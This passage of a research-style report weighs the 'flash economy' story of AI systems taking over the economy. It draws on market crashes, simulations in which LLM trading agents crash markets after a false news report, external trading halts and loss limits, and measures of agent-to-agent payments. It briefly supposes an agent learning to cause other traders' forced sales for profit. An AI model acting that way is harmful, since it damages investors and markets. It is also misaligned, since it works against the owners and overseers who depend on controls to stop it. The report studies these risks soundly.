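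Programs that must act within milliseconds have to be simple, so *m* is small and there are few strategies. As a result, large groups unintentionally buy or sell together, and σ grows in proportion to *N* instead of its square root. If 10,000 traders each look back over 16 price movements, there are 131,072 strategies and σ is about 96 in the model's units. If they look back over only three, there are 16 strategies, and the corresponding formula gives a σ between about 1,440 and 2,040, which is at least 15 times as large.

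This mechanism could matter in the flash-economy story, where the DAOs start out using the same free bargaining program. Thousands of firms might make the same offer or drop the same supplier at once. The danger would decrease if the DAOs' own research made them less alike.

Whether crowding caused the 18,520 events is much less certain, because the price data do not show who was trading. Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon argued in 2012 that such small crashes result mainly from American order-routing rules, which protect only the best price on each exchange. An order called an intermarket sweep lets a trader take the best price on every exchange and, at the same moment, buy or sell at all the worse prices on one of them. A single large order can therefore produce ten or more price changes in one direction within milliseconds and meet the definition of a crash without any other program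 reacting to it.

*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), which extends this research to trading in 2014 and 2021, mentions the behaviour of human traders as another possible mechanism. People cannot react within a few milliseconds, but a person can place the large order that sets off the price changes. The count by Johnson and colleagues is therefore good evidence of how fast automated markets can move, but weaker evidence that interaction between machines caused the movement. They invited other explanations and noted that choosing between them may require knowing who the traders were.

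They also suggested that the tiny crashes might be connected with the 2008 financial crisis, much as small cracks in an aircraft can come before a break. The ten shares with the most events all belonged to financial institutions. If they were right, failures lasting milliseconds could add up to one lasting years, which would be a much closer precedent for the flash-economy story. But investors had good reason to be nervous about bank shares in those years, and nervous trading would produce more sudden price changes whether or not those changes did any further harm.

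### Knight Capital and the 45-minute error

Knight Capital, one of the largest American stockbroking firms, suffered losses on 1 August 2012 because of a fault in its own systems; coupling between firms played little part. The SEC described the case in a disciplinary order the following year. Knight had installed new code on its order-routing system, but a technician failed to copy it to one of eight servers. On that server, orders of a new type activated an old, disused function. The function was meant to break a customer's order into smaller ones and stop when it had bought or sold enough shares, but the part that made it stop no longer worked.

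While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the system made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight did not treat such messages as alarms, and nobody acted on them. While looking for the cause after trading began, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. This activated the old function on those servers too and increased the losses.

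The Knight case is a better example of slow response than of an unplanned result from many interacting systems, because one firm's mistake explains it. Knight owned the machines, had the legal right to switch them off and was losing about $10 million a minute, yet its employees needed 45 minutes to stop them. Detection should have been easy, since the warnings had already arrived. Employees spent most of the time finding out which machine was at fault, and a hasty remedy cost more than waiting would have.

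Unlike the crash of 2010, it also had permanent effects. The exchanges cancelled trades in only a handful of the shares. Within days Knight had to raise $400 million from a group of investors, who received securities convertible into more than two-thirds of the company. Getco, a high-frequency trading firm, took Knight over in 2013. An error of less than an hour had changed who controlled a major company, though the change of control went through lawyers, boards and shareholders in the ordinary way and took months.

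### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

In cryptocurrency markets, programs did react to each other, and most of the results were not cancelled. Many crypto traders borrow heavily to increase their bets and deposit collateral with the exchange. If the price moves against a trader and the collateral becomes too small, the exchange's software automatically closes, or "liquidates", the position. When the trader has bet on rising prices, this forces a sale, which lowers the price, leaves other traders with too little collateral and causes more forced sales.

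On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and crypto prices fell sharply. The data company CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion in positions liquidated within a day, held by about 1.6 million traders. The total is uncertain because some exchanges do not report every liquidation. Some exchanges also closed profitable positions because the traders on the losing side could no longer pay.

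Crypto venues trade around the clock and have no common rule for halting together, so a pause on one would not have stopped liquidations on the rest. Prices for the same asset diverged between exchanges. On Binance, the largest exchange, a token designed to stay near one dollar briefly fell to about 65 cents while it traded much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Binance later compensated users whose collateral had lost value this way, but it did not reverse ordinary liquidations. Bitcoin recovered part of its losses within hours, then fell further in the following weeks.

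As in 2010, automatic sales caused price falls that caused more automatic sales. But this loop began with real political news, so some fall in prices was reasonable. The software enforced terms that the traders had accepted, and it transferred a great deal of wealth before most of them could act. No machine gained control of factories, land or firms outside the market.

### How far the analogy reaches

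These cases are good evidence that automated systems can together produce a result that none of their owners chose. Better goals for a single program would not necessarily have helped. A high-frequency trader that stopped trading on 6 May would have removed one more buyer, and the fund company could not see how much of the volume came from the same few firms passing contracts between themselves. This is close to Critch's argument that people should study the process as well as its members. But a change to one member might have made a large difference, because the fund company had previously sold the same number of contracts over several hours without a crash. The 2010 process was less robust than the one in Critch's story, where rivals take over the role of any firm that slows down.

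In the 2010 flash crash, the E-mini fell for about 13 minutes, whereas the DAOs in the fast story need six months to begin construction, about 20,000 times as long. People could not agree on a response in 13 minutes, but that is little evidence of what they could do in six months. Regulators wrote new rules on trading pauses and erroneous trades in the years after 2010, too late for that crash but in time for later ones. A flash economy would have to move faster than institutions that work over months, and its events would have to keep going in one direction throughout.

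Market prices tend not to do that, because outsiders can see when they are wrong. In May 2010 anyone who knew an established company could tell that its shares were worth more than a penny, and buyers returned once they trusted the market again. Kirilenko and colleagues judged that events of this sort probably have little effect on how well financial markets allocate resources and risks. If most firms traded only with other automated firms, outsiders would have less to compare those firms' prices with. But even if prices no longer revealed trouble, people would still see shortages of food or electricity.

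Cancelling trades had a similar effect. In terms of the response-time test, it moved the point of no return from the moment of a trade to some hours later, so people had time to deal with events that had lasted seconds. This worked because the trades changed only entries in accounts. A court could also void a contract between two DAOs, but it could not put ore back in the ground, and the contract becomes harder to undo once other firms rely on it. The crypto liquidations show that even account entries can be final if nobody has the authority or the wish to reverse them.

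The programs' aims differ even more. High-frequency traders try to end the day owning almost nothing, a habit Kirilenko and colleagues used in part to identify them, while successful firms in a flash economy accumulate shares, buildings and mines, and keep them. The 2010 crash happened because too few participants were willing to hold contracts, and trade broke down as buyers left. In Critch's story, the danger is that trade works too well for its participants to give it up.

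These programs also could not change their plans. The fund company's program could only sell at a set proportion of volume, and Knight's old function could only keep sending orders. An AI agent built on a language model might notice that its sales were driving down the price and sell more slowly, which would have made the 2010 crash milder. It might also learn to profit from other programs' forced sales, which would give it a reason to cause them.

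## How AI agents behave in simulated markets

An AI agent built on a language model can read the news, explain its reasoning and reconsider an order. Researchers have tested in simulated markets whether this makes crashes less likely, with mixed results. In one experiment, language models followed the crowd less than finance professionals did. In another, a few hundred simulated traders that behaved like language models crashed the market after a false news report.

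### One false report and 400 traders

The crash comes from a two-stage study, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). The first stage measured how three language models trade: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The researchers showed each model each of 108 market snapshots three times. Every snapshot listed recent prices and the agent's holding of 300 shares, and half also included an unsourced piece of bad news about the company.

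DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the news, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, they sold all or nearly all of their shares. Without the news, the models differed. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if its holding was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall but sometimes sold when it was losing money.

Wang and Saxena then gave these habits to as many as 800 simulated agents in a market for one share, whose true value stays at $100. Each agent holds 300 shares and decides once every four minutes, about as long as one published trading agent takes to reason through a decision. The market also contains value traders, who buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price drops below $100. The price falls until their buying matches everyone else's selling, so roughly

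fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second ÷ 80.

A program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second. At that rate, the formula gives a price fall of $2.50, and the simulation gave 2.6%. Four hundred agents together hold the same number of shares. If a false report reaches 14 out of 15 agents and they sell all their shares within four minutes, they sell about 467 a second, and the formula gives a fall of $5.80. The average deepest fall in the simulation was larger, at 9.6%, partly because the agents' orders arrive in bunches and each order moves the price further once the market is volatile.

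Wang and Saxena counted any fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. After the false report, the market crashed in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% of runs with 200, and every run with 300 or more. With the other two models, it also crashed in every run with 300 or more agents.

They also tested two large sales without false news: the ten-minute sale of 120,000 shares and a five-minute sale of 220,000 shares. The second sale causes a fall about as large as the one in 2010 even without any agents. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 agents.

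| | False report | Ten-minute sale | 2010-sized sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Luna agents | 9.6% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek agents | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Gemini agents | 9.5% | 4.6% | 10.8% |

All three models could start a crash, but only DeepSeek made the 2010-sized crash much worse, because it tends to sell when prices fall. When DeepSeek agents made decisions every minute instead of every four, they deepened the same crash to 35.9% because they sold sooner as prices fell.

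An agent might hold back if it could see the price falling as it sold. To test this, Wang and Saxena had Luna itself make every decision in the ten minutes after the false report, and showed it prices that reflected its agents' earlier trades. The market still crashed in nine of ten runs with 200 agents and in all five runs with 400. But the prompt didn't mention the other agents, so Luna had little chance to work out that hundreds of copies were selling at the same time.

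The result depends on how closely together the orders arrive. When each agent had its own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in 13% of runs and 600 did so in 97%. When each agent split its sale into four orders, 200 agents no longer caused any crashes, but 400 always did. It also takes more agents to crash a deeper market. When the market was five times as deep, 1,500 agents crashed it every time. That is about 1% of the agent-run accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, but they would all have to hold the same share and react to the same report.

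### Halts inside and outside the model

American exchanges pause trading in a large company's shares when the price reaches a limit and stays there for 15 seconds. In the simulation, the limit was 5% above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. The pause never started in the 300 runs with the false report, because the agents' orders arrived over four minutes and pulled the average down along with the price. In the 2010-sized crash, it started about twice per run, and with 400 DeepSeek agents it reduced the fall from 17.3% to 12.9%.

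Two other controls worked much better. One froze the agents' new orders for ten minutes after any sharp fall within a minute. The other stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3%. Neither control used the language model. Together they reduced the fall after the false report to 1.1%, and in the two large sales the price fell no further than it would have without agents.

The loss limit worked only because it stopped agents from trading. Wang and Saxena also tried the more familiar stop-loss order, which sells a holding once its price drops far enough. With stop-loss orders, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks, because each round of forced sales pushed more agents past their own limits.

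The order freeze causes modest disruption. In a calm hour, it halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average, and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. Yet Wang and Saxena found no description of a halt that works without the language model in any of 15 academic designs for trading agents. Seven had published code, none of which enforced a loss limit outside the model. These were research prototypes, and a company that connected one to a real brokerage account could add such limits itself.

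### A run on a fund

Investors can also cause a crash by rushing to take their money out before others do. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper from the European Central Bank, gave this choice to two kinds of AI investor. Fifty investors own shares in a fund, and 30 of them can decide whether to redeem their shares now or stay. Redeeming pays 1. Staying pays an amount that depends on the fund's health, θ, which lies between 0 and 1, and on *W*, the number of other investors who redeem. The fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay those who leave, so each redemption hurts the investors who stay:

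payment for staying = 2θ × (50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*).

At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody else redeems, exactly 1 if 20 others do, and about 0.79 if all 29 do. An investor's best choice therefore depends on what they expect the others to do. Below θ = 0.5 everyone should redeem, and above about 0.77 everyone should stay.

One group of investors used Q-learning, a simple algorithm that learns by trial and error, and trained for 500,000 rounds. They all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. The researchers then added a risk that the fund would default and pay nothing to those who stayed, but kept the average payment the same. The algorithms now redeemed whenever θ was below about 0.85, even though staying is the better choice above 0.77 whatever the others do.

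They did so because of how the algorithm learns. After each round it updates its estimate of what an action is worth, giving nine-tenths of the weight to the old estimate and one-tenth to the latest payment. At θ = 0.8, if everyone stays, the correct estimate for staying is 1.6. Five defaults in a row reduce it to about 0.94, less than the certain payment of 1 for redeeming. The algorithm then mostly redeems, so it rarely receives the payments that would raise its estimate of staying.

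The other group consisted of 30 separate copies of the language model DeepSeek R1, all with the same instructions. The risk of default hardly affected them, because they reasoned about average payments. They also chose correctly when θ was very low or very high. In the middle range, some redeemed and others stayed. In their written reasoning, they calculated almost perfectly how many redemptions would make staying a mistake, but they made different guesses about how many there would be.

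This disagreement disappeared when each copy received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ instead of the true figure. The copies then inferred that the others would redeem below some cut-off, and the number of redemptions closely matched economic theory. The copies coordinated poorly when they all knew the fund's health exactly and had no reason to prefer one guess about the others to another, so poor coordination is not a general trait of language models.

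### Do language models follow the crowd?

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, US Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) reran a 2009 experiment on herding. They replaced the original subjects, 32 finance professionals in London, with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. All four are now well behind the best systems.

In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private hint that is right 70% of the time, sees the earlier trades, and can buy, sell or do nothing. A trader herds by ignoring the hint and doing what most earlier traders did. The models followed their hints in 61% of decisions in one version of the experiment and 97% in another, compared with 46% and 51% for the professionals. The models never herded in either version, and when they ignored a hint, they traded against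 the crowd.

Part of this independence came from a mistake. In nearly two-thirds of their explanations, the models worked out the asset's value from their own hint alone. One agent with a bad hint bought at 15.52, reasoning that a 30% chance of 100 made the asset worth 30. It did not consider that the last four traders to act had all sold, which suggested that they had bad hints too.

Hansen and Lee then told the models when copying others would be more profitable. In the version where copying could be profitable, the models herded in 47% of decisions, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Only telling them to act like a profit-maximising professional changed very little. A real firm could not tell its agents exactly when to copy, because nobody knows in advance when the crowd is right. But a firm that trained its agents for profit might gradually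 teach them to take more notice of other traders, and so become less independent.

When Hansen and Lee used red for good hints and green for bad ones, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the wrong trade every time, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. If a thousand firms had relied on the older model, they could all have made the same mistake at once without copying each other.

### When a falling price harms the company

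In the simulation with the false report, the share is always worth $100, so a fall in its price does not harm the company. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, modelled a market in which a falling share price does harm the company, because it can make lenders more cautious and reduce the value of the company's collateral. AI systems that train on the new data then make more pessimistic predictions, which lead to more selling.

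Meng and Chen call the strength of this loop *r*. It can be read as the fraction of an initial price error that returns as a further error after one trip around the loop. In their model

*r* = φρβ / λ′.

Here φ is the share of institutions that use AI, ρ is how similar the AI systems' signals are, β is how strongly a wrong price changes the company's real value, and λ′ is how far trading moves the price. In the model, λ′ falls as more institutions adopt AI, so *r* rises faster than adoption.

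The loop multiplies losses in extreme events by 1/(1 − *r*). Meng and Chen estimate that *r* lies between 0.15 and 0.35:

- If *r* = 0.15, the multiplier is 1/0.85 ≈ 1.18, and a 10% loss becomes 11.8%.
- If *r* = 0.35, the multiplier is 1/0.65 ≈ 1.54, and a 10% loss becomes 15.4%.

If predictions and prices have no effect on real values, β is zero, so *r* is also zero and the multiplier is 1, however similar the AI systems are. Similar signals still make prices more volatile, but the loop does not amplify losses. The estimate of β is the least certain part of the calculation. Meng and Chen inferred it from how long gaps between price and value tend to last, and they acknowledge this does not prove that prices cause the changes in value.

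By this definition, *r* is zero in Wang and Saxena's simulation, yet the DeepSeek agents nearly doubled the size of a crash. Both can be true because those agents sold in response to the price itself, whereas Meng and Chen's traders act on estimates of what the company is worth. An *r* of zero therefore rules out one way of amplifying a crash but not others, such as forced sales by investors who have borrowed too much.

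### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict arises because "herding" can mean either copying others or reacting alike to the same information. Hansen and Lee tested for copying. The agents in the false-report simulation didn't copy each other, but they all read the same report and reacted the same way. Agents can therefore pass Hansen and Lee's test and still sell together whenever they receive the same news. This also fits the fund experiment, in which small differences in information made the trial-and-error investors less likely to act together.

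Firms that use the same language model may share its reactions as well as its mistakes. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, suggested that this could make markets less stable, though he did not measure the effect. Other research that Wang and Saxena summarise did measure something similar, finding that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. Under a standard formula, *n* forecasters whose errors have an average correlation *c* are worth

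*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

independent forecasters. Ten are worth 1.4 if *c* is about 0.68. A hundred with the same correlation would be worth less than 1.5, so adding more of them would hardly make the group's judgement more reliable.

Mixing models from different companies is not enough to prevent this. When Wang and Saxena mixed all three models, 200 agents still crashed the market in 92% of runs after the false report. The mixture helped more in the 2010-sized crash, where 400 mixed agents deepened the fall to 12.8% instead of 17.3%, because the Luna agents did not react to prices. The fund experiment, however, showed that copies of one model can disagree when a problem has several reasonable answers. Shared models are most dangerous when one answer seems obvious, as it did with the bad news.

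Agents' behavior also depends heavily on their instructions. Lopez-Lira found that language models kept to the trading strategy in their prompt even when it lost money. Wang and Saxena told agents to act as five types of investor, including a cautious retiree and a day trader. With this mix, 200 DeepSeek agents crashed the market in 4% of runs after the false report, down from about 92%, although 400 still crashed it every time. But Luna agents, which had not deepened the 2010-sized crash before, did so when some were told to follow price trends.

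The design of the market can by itself determine the result. Hansen and Lee let one agent trade at a time and updated the price after each trade, so a rush of simultaneous orders was impossible. The investors in the fund all chose at once, without seeing what the others did. In the false-report simulation, hundreds of orders arrived before most agents could reconsider. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the models' intelligence matters less than how firms distribute, connect and supervise them. The experiments mostly support this, though DeepSeek and Luna behaved very differently in the same market.

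*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Lewis Hammond and co-authors, divides failures among AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The split among the language models in the fund is a case of miscoordination. The crash after the false report fits these categories less well, since the agents were not trying to coordinate, fight or collude. It is closer to what Hammond and his co-authors call destabilising dynamics, in which systems that respond to each other create feedback loops.

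Few of these studies put old and new kinds of automated trader in the same market. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is preparing such a comparison, *Project Logos*, with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Language models and rule-based programs will manage portfolios under the same controlled conditions. The central banks want to see how the models interpret information, divide up capital and respond to constraints over time, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026.

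### From a price crash to a loss of control

The false-report simulation adds to the evidence from real crashes that automated firms can together produce a result nobody intended. But it is weak evidence on whether people could permanently lose control of an economy, because the share is always worth $100 and the value traders always buy when it is cheap. The price therefore recovers within minutes, and the simulation would not show a lasting loss of control even if one were possible.

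The agents also end up with less than they started with. In runs with the false report, 400 DeepSeek agents sold 63% of their investors' shares for at least 5% less than the shares' true value. An agent that panic-sells everything endangers its owner's savings, but it is unlikely to take over an industry.

People outside the simulated market could still stop the agents, because the halts and loss limits worked through the broker and needed no cooperation from the model. A ten-minute pause would also leave no one without something they needed, as pausing DAOs that supplied people's food would. A test closer to the flash-economy stories would let agents buy companies, sign long contracts and build factories over many simulated months, and then check whether human participants could still reverse what had happened.

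## How much trade machines already do with each other

The flash-economy story depends on machine-to-machine trade growing from almost nothing to most of the economy within months. Nobody knows exactly how much exists today. Published monthly figures for one widely used system of payments between programs range from about $5,000 to $2.6 billion in 2026. Fake trade explains part of this gap, and different definitions of a machine deal explain much of the rest.

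### One purchase, four ways to count it

Software can take part in a purchase to four different degrees:

- It recommends a product, and a person buys it.
- It executes an order whose terms a person has set.
- It decides for one side, while a person decides for the other.
- It decides for both sides, and no person approves the deal. This is a machine-to-machine transaction.

Suppose a café uses software to help buy 20 kilograms of coffee beans for $400. If the software only recommends, it suggests a roaster and the owner places the order. If it executes orders, the owner tells it to buy 20 kilograms from that roaster once the price falls to $20 a kilogram. If it decides, it tracks the café's stock of beans, picks the roaster and chooses the quantity, and the roaster's salesperson accepts the order. If the roaster also uses software that decides, that software sets the price and accepts the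 order.

The beans and the money are the same each time. A survey of sales in which software helped would count $400 in all four cases. A count of orders that software places would leave out the recommendation, and a count of machine-to-machine trade would include only the last case.

Even in that case, it can be unclear whether the sale counts as trade between machines. If the roaster's website accepts every order at a list price, software completes the sale, but a person set the terms, as with a vending machine. Under a stricter definition, a sale would count only if the seller's software could have refused the order or changed the price.

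### Automated markets and AI agents

Machines have traded with each other on a large scale in some markets for years, if programs that follow narrow rules count. During the 2010 flash crash, for example, high-frequency programs traded contracts with each other without a person approving each deal.

Figures for the "algorithmic share" of trading overstate how often software decides on both sides of a trade, because they usually include programs that only carry out a person's decision. The mutual fund company's program in that crash was one of these, since people had decided to sell. Suppose programs place 80% of orders, and buyers and sellers meet at random. Both sides then use a program in 64% of trades (0.8 × 0.8). If half of those orders only carry out a person's decision, software decides on both sides in 16% of trades (0.4 × 0.4).

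Software also buys and sells online advertising space. When someone opens a web page, the publisher's software can offer the empty space at auction. Advertisers' programs bid, and the winner's advertisement appears in a fraction of a second. People set the budgets and the target audience, but nobody approves each sale. Industry totals for automated advertising also include space that people sold at an agreed price, with software only delivering the advertisement.

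These markets show that people will accept automated trade on both sides when it is fast and cheap. But the flash-economy story needs agents that can buy many kinds of things, and a bidding program can't spend its leftover money on a warehouse. So far, agents with that broader ability do little of the buying themselves. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech from June, Breeden (2026) said that consumers and merchants had mainly used AI agents for recommendations, with people still making the purchase. She also said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly. Her evidence on trading firms was an industry standards body's review of practitioners' views, so it reflects what firms were willing to describe.

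Since late May 2026, customers of the American broker Robinhood have been able to give an agent a separate account, where it can trade a set sum without approval for each order. The Information reported more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July. By late September, more than 150,000 customers had opened one, according to TradingPedia's *Robinhood Rallies on AI Agents and 24/7 Trading Shift* (2026). Robinhood then put agents directly into its app. Customers can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to Roberts's *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (2026).

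The sums are still small. 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on Robinhood's October earnings call, put the assets in agents' accounts at more than $250 million. Sci-Tech Today's *Robinhood Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026) gave the company's totals as 28.7 million customers and $396 billion in assets. By those totals, about 0.5% of customers have an agent's account, but these accounts hold only about 0.06% of the assets, or roughly $1,700 each, compared with almost $14,000 for the average customer.

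All these figures come from Robinhood, which benefits if investors think its agents are popular. The company also reports nearly 30 million agent queries a day, or about 200 per account, but a query may be only a price lookup. A Robinhood manager told The Information that some customers mainly use the accounts for research and others make agents compete with each other. When an agent does trade on its own, it often trades with another machine, because Robinhood sends orders to trading firms and exchanges where a program usually takes the other side.

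### Payments through x402

The system behind the widely differing monthly figures is x402, a protocol from the crypto exchange Coinbase and the internet company Cloudflare. It lets one program pay another for data or computing:

1. A program asks a server for something that costs money.
2. The server replies with the web's old code 402, "Payment Required", and a price.
3. The program signs a payment in a stablecoin, a digital token that keeps the value of a dollar.
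4. An intermediary called a facilitator records the payment on a blockchain and pays the network fee.
5. The server delivers.

Anyone can count these payments on the blockchain, but the record does not show who controls a wallet or whether an AI chose to buy. A script that requests the same file every minute leaves the same record as an agent that has compared ten sellers. Faking demand is also cheap because the facilitator pays the fee, and it can benefit a service because public rankings order services by their number of payments.

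Headline totals therefore differ greatly from filtered ones. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, repeated an estimate that agents had made 176 million payments worth over $73 million between May 2025 and April 2026. For almost the same period, Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* reported 109.6 million x402 payments worth $15.0 million, after removing tests and suspected trades between wallets with the same owner. The average payment is about 14 cents, although Visa's article calls it a fraction of a cent. Visa is building payment services for agents, so it has no obvious reason to understate this market.

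The filter, made by the data company Artemis, marked an average of 64% of x402 transactions as fake from November 2025 to February 2026, according to the crypto research firm Four Pillars. Artemis keeps the exact rules secret so that operators can't evade them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the result.

In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, made on Coinbase's blockchain Base between September 2025 and June 2026. They used a method that others can inspect, grouping wallets that had received their money from the same source, then checking whether each payment left its group.

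About 21% of the payments were fictitious, because a wallet paid itself or the money never left a closed group. Another 64% went between linked wallets, and only 15% reached anyone outside. In one group, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which sent 98% of the money back to the source. The operator spent less than $7,000 to create this apparent demand.

Linked wallets do not prove fraud, since a company may hold wallets for many real customers. Ling and colleagues therefore gave a range for independent trade, from $187,861, the amount that reached services advertised in a public catalogue, to $20.3 million, the amount they could not prove fictitious. Customers of the advertised services were mostly active during part of the day, while the fictitious payers were active around the clock. This suggests that people triggered many of the purchases that look most genuine.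 If so, software did not make the whole decision even on the buyer's side.

The seller's software decides even less, since most sellers charge a fixed price per request. The 11 addresses that advertised a more flexible pricing scheme had earned at most about $1,000 in total, so very little x402 trade would meet the stricter definition of a machine-to-machine deal.

In *Who's Actually Paying?*, written for the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) tried to separate agents from scripts. He began with $52.7 million in payments since May 2025 and removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. He then counted payers as possible agents if their payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in price. These payers accounted for $1.9 million, or 7.5% of the remainder. Only about $150,000, or 0.6%, came from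 payers that passed a stricter test, which also required activity over several months and either public registration as an agent or purchases from more than one seller. He estimated that agents currently spend roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month. This may be too low, because both tests exclude an agent that keeps buying one service at a fixed price.

Filtered figures do not show steady growth either. a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* describes a 30-day period with $24 million in reported payments, $3 million on the blockchain and $1.6 million after filtering. a16z crypto invests in crypto companies, so the low final figure goes against its interest. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* reports that filtered volume had fallen 77% from its November 2025 peak of $5.15 million, even though the number of payments had recovered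 by May 2026.

More recent counts show millions of tiny payments. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 11.6 million payments on Base in the 30 days to early August, worth $639,049, or an average of 5.5 cents each. They found five sellers for every buyer and described an active market, but they did not remove self-dealing. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) describes a wallet on Base that paid a single address 13.2 million times in 52 days. In August the median seller on Base earned $2.50, and fewer than 6% of July's sellers received any payment.

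Busy sellers lasted much longer. Of those with at least 1,000 payments in July, 97% were still receiving money in August. These sellers may be the start of a real market, but Ling and colleagues found that payers' wallets in fictitious and linked groups also stay active for a long time, so survival alone is weak evidence of real trade.

### Better measures than volume

The $2.6 billion in Bitquery's title is the correct total for all payments on five blockchains that used the same kind of signature as x402, but most of it was not trade by agents. About 88% of the money went through one contract that people use to move their own dollars between blockchains, which involves no sale. Bitquery's figure for agents, about $57,000, is too low because it consists entirely of one-cent payments on a single blockchain, Polygon.

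Volume is also misleading when the goods are real. Suppose a program buys a tonne of copper for $10,000, and programs then resell it 1,000 times, adding ten cents each time. Total sales exceed $10 million, but the copper's price has risen by only $100 and nobody has mined any more of it. Counting transactions can also understate the importance of trade, since a single contract for a power station could matter more than a billion payments for weather data.

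One better indicator is the share of the economy's value added that comes from deals with no human on either side. A firm's value added is the price of what it sells minus the cost of what it bought from others to produce it. If an agent pays $70 for data and computing and sells a forecast to another agent for $100, it adds $30. Tax authorities that collect value-added tax already gather firms' sales and purchases. They would need one more entry on each electronic invoice, showing whether a person approved the deal at either end. They would also have to check how often the approvers refuse, because a person who approves a thousand deals an hour is barely reviewing them.

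A second indicator is the share of agents' income that they spend on other agents. Call it *a*, and let *H* be the income that agents receive from people and from firms that people run. If agents spend the same share of all their income on each other, their total income is

*Y* = *H* + *aY* = *H* / (1 − *a*).

With *H* at $1 million, total income is $1.25 million if *a* is 0.2 and $10 million if *a* is 0.9. As *a* approaches 1, agents need less and less income from people to keep trading. Scott Alexander doubted that anyone would finance this closed loop.

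On a blockchain, researchers could calculate *a* by grouping wallets by owner and tracing what each agent pays to agents with other owners. The x402 data suggest that *a* is low. Ling and colleagues found that almost no wallets both paid and sold, and that money hardly ever flowed in both directions. But a seller may spend its income through a bank, which the blockchain doesn't record, so a full calculation would also need company accounts.

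The third indicator is the share of physical inputs, such as electricity, steel, land and machines, that software buys without human approval. Large companies' purchasing systems usually record who approved an order, so a statistical office could ask a sample of firms for the value of orders for these inputs that no person approved, and divide it by their total spending on them. It should publish the results by industry, because an average could hide full automation in electricity or food. It should also separate purchases by agents that choose suppliers from those by old stock-control programs that reorder the same part when stock runs low.

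This indicator would show how far trouble among agents could spread. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call an agent economy "permeable" when it and the human economy affect each other. They expect current trends to produce a large, highly permeable agent economy that nobody designed. If agents trade only data with each other, a crash among them may cost their owners money, but if they also buy a city's fuel, a crash could leave homes without heating.

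### Twelve doublings

Suppose machine-to-machine deals make up 0.01% of all transactions. To reach 50%, their share must grow 5,000-fold, which takes

log₂(50 / 0.01) = log₂ 5,000 ≈ 12.3 doublings.

| Time per doubling | Time from 0.01% to 50% |
|---|---|
| 12 days | 5 months |
| 1 month | About 1 year |
| 11 weeks | 2.6 years |
| 1 year | 12.3 years |

Critch's DAOs would need to double their share of all transactions every 12 days to get from 0.01% to half by day 150. Robinhood's agent accounts doubled in about 11 weeks, between early July and late September. Even this slower pace may not last, because a new product often grows fastest while its keenest customers are joining.

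The number of payments can grow much faster. On Base, x402 payments rose about 16-fold from October to November 2025. But the number of payers fell by a third, and three wallets that paid themselves made up nearly half of the increase. To anyone relying on the payment count, this would have looked close to a flash economy, even though there was little trade.

The forecast also depends on the starting point, which is uncertain. Ling and colleagues gave a 108-fold range for independent trade, which equals 6.8 doublings. That is a difference of almost seven months if trade doubles every month and almost seven years if it doubles every year.

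Machines could make half of all transactions and still account for a tiny part of the economy. If machine payments average 5.5 cents and human payments average $50 (an invented figure), machines that make half of the payments move about 0.1% of the money. To move half of the money, they would have to make about 900 payments for every human one, so the ratio of machine to human payments would have to double nearly ten more times.

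A sudden jump could still come from people who already use agents. Someone who lets software choose a holiday and then presses "buy" may need only an app update to let it pay as well. If millions accepted such an update, software would start making the purchases it now recommends, without any growth in the number of users. Breeden said technology firms, payment systems and merchants were working to automate this last step. They still have to settle how users give consent and who pays when an agent makes a mistake.

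The incentive to drop human approval is strongest for small purchases. CryptoSlate estimated that confirming a payment costs 3 to 10 cents of a person's time at a wage of $25 an hour. That is more than the price of a one-cent data request but negligible on a $100,000 order for steel. Firms have good reason to automate millions of tiny purchases long before they stop checking the orders that supply mines and factories.

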